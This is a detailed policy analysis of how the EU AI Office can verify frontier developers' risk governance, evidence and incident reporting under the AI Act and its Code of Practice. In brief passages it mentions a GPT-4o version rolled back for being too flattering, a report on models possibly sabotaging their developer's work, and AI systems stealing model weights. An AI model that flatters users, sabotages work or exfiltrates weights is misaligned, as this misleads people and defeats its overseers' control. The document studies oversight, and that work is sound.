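A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The listed examples include new capabilities, new uses, serious incidents, near misses and advances in evaluation methods that cast doubt on earlier results. For its most capable models on the market, the signatory must also provide an updated report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will follow within a month, or the model counts as no riskier than another that has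 already passed. None of the examples concerns the organisation itself, so Larkfield would have to update the report after losing half its safety staff only if their departure undermined its case for the model's safety.

### Records that signatories hold until asked

Under Measure 10.1, signatories must keep up-to-date descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safety mitigations. They must retain these for at least ten years after release and provide them on request.

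Most organisational evidence falls into a looser category, which covers the "processes, measures, and key decisions" involved in managing systemic risk. Signatories must keep track of this information but may store it in different places and compile it when the AI Office asks. The ten-year retention rule comes before this category in the text and does not seem to apply to it, so the Code sets no clear minimum period for keeping board minutes or rejected budget requests. Reports on serious incidents have their own five-year rule.

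This arrangement saves companies from preparing a lot of paperwork that might never be read. But it also lets them choose what to include after they know why the AI Office is interested. If Larkfield's lawyers wrote an account of a release decision a year later, it would be weaker evidence than the emails in which staff argued about the decision.

### The evidence for each duty

The table shows which evidence the Code requires signatories to send or publish, with examples of what they could hold until asked.

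| Duty | Sent without being asked | Held until asked | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | The allocation of responsibilities, in the Framework; how the company decided to proceed, in the Model Report | Minutes, audit findings, the Framework assessment | A summary of the Framework if necessary, with no required contents on responsibility |
| Resources | At most a high-level description in the Framework; access and resources of evaluation teams, in the Model Report | Budgets, staff numbers, requests for computing power | Nothing specific |
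| Culture | At most a high-level description in the Framework | Survey results, promotion criteria, logs of staff concerns | Nothing specific |
| Security | Measures needed at each risk level, in the Framework; the Security Goal, all measures and available outside reviews, in the Model Report | Access logs, alerts, registers of where parameters are stored | A high-level description of measures, if a summary of the Model Report is necessary |
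| Incident reporting | Initial, intermediate and final reports on serious incidents | Investigation files, most records of near misses | Nothing specific |

The imbalance partly reflects the law, because Article 55 names cybersecurity and incident reporting but not budgets or culture. But the AI Office automatically receives the least evidence about the duties for which it depends most on a company's own records. Nobody can test from outside whether researchers are afraid to object to a release, whereas outside specialists can test a company's network defences by attacking them.

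### A fuller entry in METR's example Framework

METR's example shows how much more a signatory could write. The example's chapter on risk responsibility contains many promises that an outsider could check. METR does not recommend the text or consider it state of the art, and warns that it may not fully comply with the Code.

The imaginary developer has a board-level committee, or another independent body, that meets at least quarterly and can take serious concerns to the rest of the board without going through the chief executive. The head of internal audit reports directly to the board and may interview researchers and attend their meetings. At least once a quarter, independent outsiders answer questions about the company's risks. Employees can comment anonymously on the resulting report, which the company shares privately with its board and relevant government bodies. The AI Office could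 check fairly quickly whether these meetings took place and these reports exist.

On resources, the example gives a lot of detail about information but almost none about money. The people responsible for risk must be able to find out, for instance, whether internal models are far more capable than the public knows, and whether a small group of employees could copy the weights or divert much of the computing power. But the entries for financial and computational resources only name those resources. A company that copied them would not reveal how many people were on its risk team.

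"We allocate appropriate resources to systemic risk" might pass as a high-level description, but it would give the AI Office nothing to check. Larkfield could instead report that its risk office had filled 12 of 14 posts, that evaluators had received 90% of the computing time they requested in the last quarter, and that the audit committee had reviewed both figures in May. The AI Office could then compare these claims with payroll records, usage logs and minutes. The figures would give it a starting point, but they would not prove that the resources were appropriate, since the evaluators might have asked for too little.

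In the chapter on culture, the company promises to meet the Code's optional indicators and makes further promises, some based on California's SB 53. The company will not use confidentiality agreements to stop employees from disclosing concerns about systemic risk. People who report a concern receive an update at least monthly, and directors see all reports and the company's responses at least quarterly, except reports that accuse them personally.

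One of METR's promises on culture is a mistake. It commits the company to survey its staff regularly and to find that they are comfortable raising concerns. No company can promise how its employees will answer an anonymous survey, and one that did would have a reason to influence the answers. A better promise would be to send the AI Office the full results, whatever they are.

### What signatories have published

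Signatories' published policies usually contain less about the organisation than METR's example does. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), which compares several developers' policies with the Code, found that xAI's policy identified no oversight body.

Even less information was public about incident reporting. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly published reports on people who had misused their models. These reports are useful, but they do not show who inside the company would notify a regulator, or how quickly.

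OpenAI gave the Institute more detail in a survey. It described formal response plans with thresholds for escalating problems, staff on call, and the ability to withdraw a model update worldwide. It said it had used that ability when a version of GPT-4o became too flattering. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, was more precise in some respects, reporting that it could restore an earlier version within 12 hours, had named an incident commander and had held a live drill in the past year. These claims are unverified, but they show that companies can describe their emergency arrangements in specific terms without obvious harm.

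Most practices in the Code's third draft had some precedent in the industry. Stelling and colleagues found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures they examined.

### How independent assessors score the Frameworks

Researchers at SaferAI, which assesses AI risk management, scored 12 companies' policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0%, if the policy did not mention the practice, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. A promise that a company "will" do something earned more than a statement that it "may". Two researchers scored the policies, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency.

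Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The median for risk governance, which includes decision-making, audit, board oversight and culture, was 20%. A company that adopted its competitors' best provision on each governance criterion would have scored 75%. This was the largest gap in any of the four areas assessed, which suggests that companies could improve their governance commitments considerably without inventing anything new.

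For the Future of Life Institute's broader *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. They could weight the indicators within each subject as they chose, and the Institute averaged their grades. The table below combines the two assessments for signatories of the safety chapter.

| Signatory | Overall score, SaferAI | Governance score, SaferAI | Safety framework grade, Institute | Governance and accountability grade, Institute |
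|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | C- |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | D | F |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Mistral AI | Not scored | Not scored | F | F |

The assessments agree on several weaknesses. In SaferAI's assessment, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit. Reviewers for the Institute's index objected that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group and that Google DeepMind lacks clear decision-making authority. These criticisms concern arrangements that companies are to define under Measure 8.1.

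SaferAI measured policies against a deliberately ambitious standard, and some of the policies predate the final Code, so a score of 20% does not mean that a company has complied with a fifth of the Code. SaferAI also scored whether companies had made commitments, not how good those commitments were. For example, Anthropic received 75% for its risk officer, even though its chief science officer had held that post. SaferAI had also helped write the policy of G42, which came third.

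The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and that its method may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document. It also takes positions on AI policy, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, but that indicator belongs to a different subject and does not count towards the grades in the table.

Outside scores are an uncertain guide to what the AI Office has received. Mistral got an F, and the Institute found no published safety framework, although Mistral had promised in 2024 to publish one. But the Code requires signatories to send their Frameworks to the AI Office, not always to publish them. Mistral may have sent a detailed document that no reviewer has seen, or it may have had no model that required one. The grade is a fair judgement of Mistral's openness, but it does not establish whether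 the company has met Commitment 1.

### Anthropic's policy rewrite and the changelog

Whenever a signatory updates its Framework, Measure 1.3 requires a changelog that describes how and why the text has changed. This matters because updates can weaken a company's policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found several commitments that had become weaker without a clear justification, and noted that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat if the company does not explain the change.

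"Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy" (Anthropic, April 2026) describes version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February, as a comprehensive rewrite. "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

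After a rewrite on this scale, so much has moved or changed at once that a comparison of the two texts is hard to follow. If the company is frank, the changelog is then the easiest place for a regulator to find the important change. To take two invented entries, Anthropic could accurately have written that it had "reorganised the policy around regular risk reports", or that it had "removed the promise to pause alone, because less careful competitors would continue". Only the second includes the weakened promise and a reason that the AI Office could challenge.

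A changelog can also reveal that a company removed a promise before breaking it. The next Framework assessment may record no non-adherence in such a case, because the company followed the rules in force at the time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes a similar sequence at xAI. The company's draft policy contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final policy, published in August, omitted them. The Code's changelog rule would not have covered this change, because it applies to updates of a Framework and not to changes between a draft and the first version.

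Anthropic's reason for the change is that if one careful company stops and its competitors do not, the most advanced models may come from developers with weaker safeguards. The reviewers of the Future of Life Institute's index were not persuaded. One wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the panel found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the panel called this "moving the goalposts". If every company makes its standards depend on its competitors', all the standards can fall without any company breaking its own policy.

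The same reviewers still gave Anthropic the highest grade for its safety framework, partly for its detailed thresholds, responsible officer and plans for outside reviews of compliance. So a policy can describe an organisation relatively well while promising less about what the organisation will do.

As a signatory, Anthropic also remains bound by Measure 4.2, which allows it to proceed with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The Measure has no exception for a company that is behind its competitors. But Anthropic writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the AI Office would need to check whether the weaker promise had affected those criteria.

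The scaling policy may not be the document that Anthropic sends to the AI Office, because the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. If that is its Framework under the Code, the changelog rule would not apply to the scaling policy, even if the scaling policy had more influence on the company's decisions. The AI Office should therefore ask which internal policies govern a release and whether they match the Framework it has received.

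### Public summaries and candour

Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They do not have to publish a Framework summary if all their models count as about as safe as, or safer than, models that have already passed. METR lists weaker public transparency requirements among the changes between the third draft and the final Code.

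If a signatory publishes a summary of a Model Report, the summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and of the safety and security measures. The Code sets no minimum contents for a summary of the Framework, so a company could leave out the section on responsibilities. This is a strange choice, because governance information, such as how often the board's risk committee meets, is usually less dangerous to publish than a list of security measures, which might help a thief.

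California's SB 53 fills part of the gap by requiring large developers to publish their frameworks and allowing fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. This makes the commitments more meaningful, but it also encourages companies to commit to less. A lawyer who expects journalists, competitors and courts to read the framework may replace "the risk officer can stop a release" with "the risk officer may raise concerns".

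Giving the AI Office a confidential version avoids some of this pressure. Article 78 of the Act protects what signatories submit, so a company can admit that it has struggled to fill its risk posts without telling its competitors. If companies had to publish their staff surveys, employees in small teams might also fear being identified.

Outsiders cannot check whether the public summary fairly represents the confidential document. The requirement to send the Framework unredacted also covers only what the company has written down. Larkfield can still avoid disclosing a dispute between its risk officer and its head of research by leaving it out of the Framework.

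Independent reviewers could check the public version without the company having to publish everything. METR's example Framework includes a commitment to show all redacted text to an outside expert, who comments on whether the redactions are appropriate. Anthropic did this in 2025, with METR as the reviewer, for a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. The Code does not require such a check, although one would be fairly cheap for a company that already hires outside evaluators. The AI Office could make a similar comparison itself, because it should have both the published summary and the full text.

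## How the AI Office can judge an organisation

In the Framework and the Model Report, a company describes itself. To check this description, the AI Office can demand more documents, test the model and open a case that may end in a fine. Lawmakers designed these powers mainly with models in mind, and some work poorly for judging how a company is run.

### From dialogue to fines

The AI Office prefers to start by holding "technical compliance dialogues" with companies. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these its "first tool of choice". The Office has held such dialogues since 2025 and expects to hold more. It may use its formal powers where the dialogues are not sufficient.

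The mildest formal power is the request for information under Article 91 of the Act. The Commission can demand the documents a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The additional information is more useful for judging an organisation, because it can include the minutes, budgets and survey results that the Code leaves with the signatory. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. It can go only to the provider of the model, so the Office cannot use it to compel answers from a cloud company, an outside evaluator or a former employee.

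Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. In both cases it first consults the AI Board, which represents the member states. The part of Article 92 that most directly concerns the organisation is a structured dialogue, which the Office may hold with the provider before requesting access to the model. The dialogue covers the provider's internal testing, safeguards and procedures.

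The wording of Article 93, which covers corrective measures, makes organisational failings hard to correct. The Commission can request measures to bring a provider into line with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but this general power does not extend to Article 55, on systemic risk. For systemic risk, the Commission can request mitigation measures if an evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It therefore probably could not order Larkfield, the hypothetical company from earlier sections, to appoint a risk officer merely because it had none. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but that would be a drastic response to the lack of a risk officer.

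A negotiated solution is more promising. A provider can offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding. For example, Larkfield might commit to moving its evaluators out of the research department. The Office could then enforce a specific organisational commitment of a kind that Article 55 does not contain.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €90 million, the maximum fine would be €15 million, a sixth of its annual turnover. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, fails to answer a request or answers it misleadingly, refuses access to a model, or ignores a requested measure. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or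 increase the fine.

Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He compared this with the early enforcement of EU rules on data protection and network security. He also thought that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a penalty.

### Access, outside experts and the right to reply

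The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

The Commission can request access to a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and this access can match or exceed what the provider's own employees have. The provider must not impose constraints that materially hinder the evaluation. This is a large change from the spring, when access depended on providers' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but that Anthropic had made no such offer for its Mythos model after four or five meetings.

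An evaluator with employee-level access can learn a little about the organisation. If they can open the model's parameter files with an ordinary researcher's account, the company is not restricting access as the Code requires. But an evaluation mostly measures the model. A harmless result may mean that the company is careful, or only that the model is too weak to be dangerous. It does not indicate whether anybody could have stopped the release if the result had been worse.

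The Commission may also require a provider to switch off logs that would track the Commission's activity, so that the provider cannot study the tests. This is in tension with Commitment 6, under which providers monitor access to model parameters to detect theft. The Regulation allows the Commission to do this only as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation, and it might be sensible for a third party to keep the logs.

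The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list or by public procurement, and can appoint members of the Act's scientific panel directly. When it assesses an expert's independence, it considers shared ownership, staff and resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert, which is probably unavoidable because many of the people who can evaluate the most advanced models have worked for the companies that build them. A provider may object to an expert in writing, and the Commission can end the appointment if serious doubts arise.

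Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to respond in at most 50 pages, plus evidence. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) shows that the March draft allowed 14 days. The provider can see the documents that the findings mention, with confidential parts removed.

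In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the conduct was continuous, the period starts when the conduct ends. A request for information restarts the period, which normally cannot exceed ten years in total. The Code sets no clear minimum period for keeping board minutes, so a signatory that discards them after two years may lack the evidence to defend itself.

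### Interviews and inspections

The AI Office has no power to enter a company's offices or question its staff to check compliance with the Article 55 duties. The Commission has both powers over very large online platforms under the Digital Services Act, although it can interview people only with their consent.

The AI Act now provides for inspections of AI systems, not models. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* contains the rule, which the July 2026 amendments added. Officials may enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy records, seal rooms, and ask staff for explanations and record the answers. According to Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, the Office is responsible for systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and for systems that form part of very large platforms or search engines.

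Several signatories sell such systems. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own models, so the Office could probably inspect OpenAI's European premises over a suspected breach involving ChatGPT. Article 75a restricts the use of information from the inspection to the purposes of the Act, which include the rules on models. Information from an inspection about a chatbot might therefore help a case about risk management.

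This route has narrow limits. Officials must tell the company the subject and purpose of the inspection, and can examine only material relevant to their tasks. If they came to check whether a chatbot identifies itself as a machine, they could hardly justify reading the risk committee's papers. In competition law, the Court of Justice has allowed the Commission to open a new inquiry into something its inspectors found by chance, but not to search for it under the pretext of inspecting something else. The premises must also be in the EU, and many signatories do their research in California. Because the rules on high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, the Office has fewer grounds for an inspection until then.

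For models, the Office must rely on written questions and voluntary conversations. A company can have its lawyers draft every written answer, but it is harder to prepare an engineer to explain in person why she repeated a test. Supervisors in other fields value interviews for this reason.

### What a finding must rest on

The Commission can fine a company for breaching the AI Act but not for breaching the Code, so a case about roles, budgets or culture has to be based on the duty in Article 55(1)(b) to assess and mitigate systemic risk.

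Suppose evaluators at Larkfield warn their manager that the company's tests miss a biological capability. The manager tells them to drop the matter because a launch is two weeks away, and Larkfield releases the model without further tests or safeguards. The infringement is the failure to assess and mitigate the risk. The manager's reply shows that the company knew of the problem, which makes the failure at least negligent. If Larkfield had ignored similar warnings for a year, that would also bear on the gravity and duration of the infringement, which the Commission considers when it sets the fine.

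Now suppose the manager is equally dismissive, but another team happens to run the missing test and adds the right safeguard. Larkfield's culture is just as bad, but the Commission would struggle to prove an infringement because the company did assess and mitigate the risk. The Commission would have to argue that relying on luck does not count as mitigating risk. That argument is somewhat persuasive because the duty applies throughout a model's life, but no court has accepted it.

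The Commission can fine a provider more easily for a false answer about its organisation than for a breach of Article 55, and the maximum fine is the same. If Larkfield writes that its evaluators have no ties to the research department, but payroll records show that the head of research sets their bonuses, the Commission can fine it for supplying incorrect information without proving that anyone faced a greater risk as a result. The first fine over organisational matters could well be for this kind of false description.

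Signing the Code can reduce a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code of practice into account when it sets the amount. The Article does not specify a percentage. The reduction should be largest for a signatory that tried to follow the Code but made a mistake. A signatory that ignored a Measure would struggle to argue that it did not know what the Commission expected, and its signature might even help to prove negligence.

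### Ranking the duties by how testable they are

The table starts with the duty that the Office can test most easily.

| Duty | Question the Office could ask | Answer that would satisfy it | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated incident reports | When did you first learn that your model was involved, and when did you report it? | Two dates within the deadline, with the message that first alerted staff | The victim's or customer's record of when it contacted the company |
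| Structural facts about responsibility | Who monitors systemic risk, and what else does this person run? | A named executive with no role in research or product, and the date of appointment | Meeting minutes, research approvals and accounts from former staff |
| Technical security controls | Who can read the parameters, and how do you know? | A current list of people and devices that matches the access logs | Outside specialists try to copy a dummy file the size of the model |
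| "Appropriate" resources | Which planned risk tests did you cancel or shorten last year, and why? | A short list, with reasons other than a lack of staff or computing power | Processor logs, compared with what the evaluators first requested |
| Risk culture | Which decisions changed because somebody objected? | Dated objections, the changed decisions, and objectors whose careers did not suffer | Conversations with objectors who agree to talk, and whistleblowers' reports |

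Incident reports come first because they are the easiest to check. The AI Office can compare two dates, and someone outside the company often has a record of one of them. Organisational roles are nearly as easy to check, since a person either runs a research team or does not. Titles can still mislead, so the question covers what else the person runs.

Security controls rank below roles because a test covers only one method of attack at one moment. If a team with a budget of €50,000 fails to steal the dummy file, the AI Office learns little about whether the controls would stop the attacker described in the Code, who has €1 million and several months. It would learn far more if the team succeeded.

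Resources are hard to judge because the Code does not say how many evaluators a company needs, although the Office can find out exactly how many it employs. The Office can avoid choosing a number by asking which tests were cancelled for lack of resources, but this may miss tests for which evaluators never requested computing time because they expected a refusal. Comparing several developers would help, and the Office is one of the few bodies with confidential information from all of them. If four companies with similar models each use around 5% of their computing power for risk evaluation and a fifth company uses 0.5%, the fifth should have to explain why.

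Culture comes last because both the facts and the standard are unclear, as the discussion of staff surveys showed. Article 55 also imposes specific duties on incident reporting and security controls, so the Office has the strongest legal basis for two of the three subjects it can test best. Its legal basis and evidence are both weak for culture and resources.

### Checking a safety role against three sources

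After its reorganisation, Larkfield writes in its Framework that a chief risk officer conducts every assessment before release and that the research department has no influence over his team. The Office decides to test these claims for a model that Larkfield released in June 2027.

The AI Office requests the minutes of all executive committee meetings from January to June, which prevents Larkfield from submitting only the most favourable ones. The minutes show that the committee approved the release on 3 June and that the risk officer presented his assessment on 10 June. Larkfield replies that the approval was conditional on the assessment, but the minutes contain no such condition.

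The budget raises another doubt. The research department still pays nine of the 14 members of the risk officer's team. Larkfield says the budget transfer has to wait for the new financial year. That is plausible for salaries, but it does not explain why Dr Ames, the head of research, decided the nine employees' bonuses in March.

Then an evaluator reports anonymously that Ames told the team in May to repeat a test with fewer attempts per task, after the first result had exceeded Larkfield's threshold of 50%. This change would lower the result considerably. A model with a 10% chance of completing a task on each attempt will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time, but in three attempts only about 27% of the time.

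The evaluator could be mistaken or have a grudge, and a software fault might have spoiled the first test. The Office asks the evaluator for the name of the test through its secure inbox. It then requests the logs of every evaluation from April to June, because Ames would know that somebody had talked if the Office asked about only one test in May. The logs show a run with ten attempts, then a run with three. Nobody recorded a fault between them, and the assessment of 10 June includes only the second run.

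Each source could have an innocent explanation, but together they suggest that Ames still controls the tests and that the risk officer presents the results. Larkfield would lose the presumption of fulfilment under Measure 8.1. The Commission would also have grounds to investigate whether the company had evaluated the model properly under Article 55(1)(a) and mitigated its risks under Article 55(1)(b). If Larkfield had repeated the claim about research in reply to a request, it could face a separate fine for giving misleading information.

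If all three sources had supported the Framework, the Office could have been fairly confident that the role existed in practice for this release. It would still not have known whether the risk officer would object to a release that the chief executive badly wanted.

### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission used its new powers within a month of receiving them, but sources disagree on the date. Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the EU authorities, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Press reports support the earlier date. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the requests for information had already gone out. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques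 de sécurité*, published the same day, Virkkunen said that the Commission had used the powers that week. The later date may come from her LinkedIn post of the following weekend, which Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes.

There were two sets of questions, one on safety and security and one on copyright and training data. Sources differ on how many companies received each set. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) puts the Commission's total at more than 30 companies, while Mondaq applies that figure to the copyright questions alone. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Virkkunen later said about ten companies with the most advanced models had received the safety questions and about 20 had received the copyright questions. Those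 two figures add up to roughly the Commission's total, so most of the companies were probably not asked about safety.

Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) gives the most detail on the safety questions. The Commission asked how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, and how they would stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked what access companies give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

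None of the published topics concerns risk officers, budgets or culture. The question about recommendations comes closest, because a company that can show what it did about each of an evaluator's recommendations gives some evidence of how it handles bad news. The Commission also sent companies guidance on how to conduct external evaluations, and can compare their answers with it.

According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules on AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, although any answer it gives must not be misleading. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models. It requires the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if the provider does not. The requests therefore appear to be binding despite their title. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) also describes the requests to Chinese companies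 as binding, and Virkkunen had said before August that requests would become mandatory.

In October, Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients and confirmed that Chinese companies had received questions too, without naming them. The further questions that OpenAI and Anthropic received in November were about the summer's incidents. Uuk reports that on 16 November the AI Office updated the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, on its enforcement work. By early December the Commission had not published any answers or findings, or announced a formal investigation.

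### Staff, scientists and whistleblowers

The Office has few people for this work. Before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That would be about four people for each of the ten or so companies with the most advanced models if they did nothing else, but they also write guidance, answer providers' questions and test models. A recruitment notice in the Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act Explorer* advertised 40 new enforcement posts in technical, legal and operational work, with a deadline of 8 September. Those recruits could not have started in time to help draft the August requests, and may not have started yet.

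The Office can buy some expertise. The European Commission has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, with one lot covering the evaluation of AI agents. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing, apparently Professor Abate, who, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, has a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer sciences. These are sensible choices for judging models, but judging an organisation takes auditors, experienced supervisors and perhaps psychologists, and none of the announcements mentions them.

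The scientific panel is a group of independent experts, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh with Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. It can send the Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, and it can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its tasks. The panel could notice that a company's published test results look implausible, but its members have no more right than the Office to enter the company and ask for an explanation.

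Insiders can fill part of that gap through the Office's anonymous whistleblower tool. It accepts reports in any EU language, and Help Net Security reports that the Office has documented internal procedures to protect whistleblowers' identities. The tool may be the Office's best source of information about an organisation's culture, since employees can describe unrecorded conversations.

The rules on access to the file create a risk for these people. Under the Implementing Regulation, anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission documents agrees that the accused company may gain access to them. The company itself sees only documents with the confidential parts removed. A few outside lawyers and technical experts it hires can normally read the whole file but must not pass on the contents. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosing it would do too much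 harm. Even an anonymous report can reveal who wrote it, for example if only six people attended the meeting it describes. The Office could reduce the risk by using the report to decide what to request, then building its case on the company's own records.

### Whether the Office can check more than paper

A sceptic would say that the Office is only reading documents that companies write about themselves. It cannot interview staff about a model, and the company controls most of the records. A good legal team can make a chaotic organisation look orderly, and four officials per company would not notice the difference.

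As with risk culture, the objection is weaker for records created in the course of work. To fake an independent risk officer, Larkfield would have had to alter its minutes, payroll and test logs to match one another, and trust 14 evaluators to stay silent. A fine for supplying misleading information could also cost more than hiring a real risk officer.

Comparing sources works only if the Office knows what to ask for and a record exists. Pressure that a manager applies in conversation, for example, leaves no record. A comparison can also prove that a claim is false, but it cannot show whether a truthful company has done enough. Even if three documents all list 14 people on the risk team, that does not show that 14 is an appropriate number.

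The Office can make better use of its small staff by choosing samples itself. Each year it could select two releases and five internal complaints and demand every record about them. A company would not know in advance which records to prepare. The Office would probably learn more from these records than from a general description of the company's risk management, and spend less time reading.

On balance, the reply to the sceptic succeeds for claims about who did what and when, but only partly for claims about resources. Whether it succeeds for claims about culture depends heavily on whether insiders come forward.

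### Third-party compliance reviews

Third-party compliance reviews, in which an independent outsider examines whether a company follows its own safety framework, would give the Office some of what it lacks. Aidan Homewood and colleagues propose them in a 2025 paper, *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, and argue that they would make companies more likely to keep their commitments and would reassure people inside and outside the company. They also expect costs, security risks and possible damage to a company's reputation, and suggest that practices from other industries could reduce these.

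A reviewer invited by the company can do things the AI Office cannot, such as interview evaluators in San Francisco or sit in on a release meeting. The Code does not require such a review of the organisation as a whole. If a company has already commissioned one, the Commission can request the report under Article 91. The Commission could also accept a company's commitment to regular reviews and make it binding under Article 93, provided that the reviews help to mitigate a systemic risk.

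The weakness is that the company pays the reviewer and may not hire a harsh one again. The EU's Digital Services Act already addresses this problem for very large platforms, which must pay for an independent audit every year of their compliance with their legal duties and their commitments under codes of conduct. The Act bans fees that depend on the result and excludes auditors who have recently sold the platform other services related to the matters they audit. Lawmakers could copy these rules for AI developers, although there are fewer qualified reviewers.

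How much the Office could rely on such a review would depend on how it was done. At Larkfield, a reviewer who spoke to ten people chosen by Dr Ames would learn little. The Office would get much better evidence from one who picked 20 people from the payroll, promised them anonymity and listed every document the company had refused to provide. The reviewer should also send the report to the Office and to Larkfield on the same day, so that Larkfield cannot soften it first.
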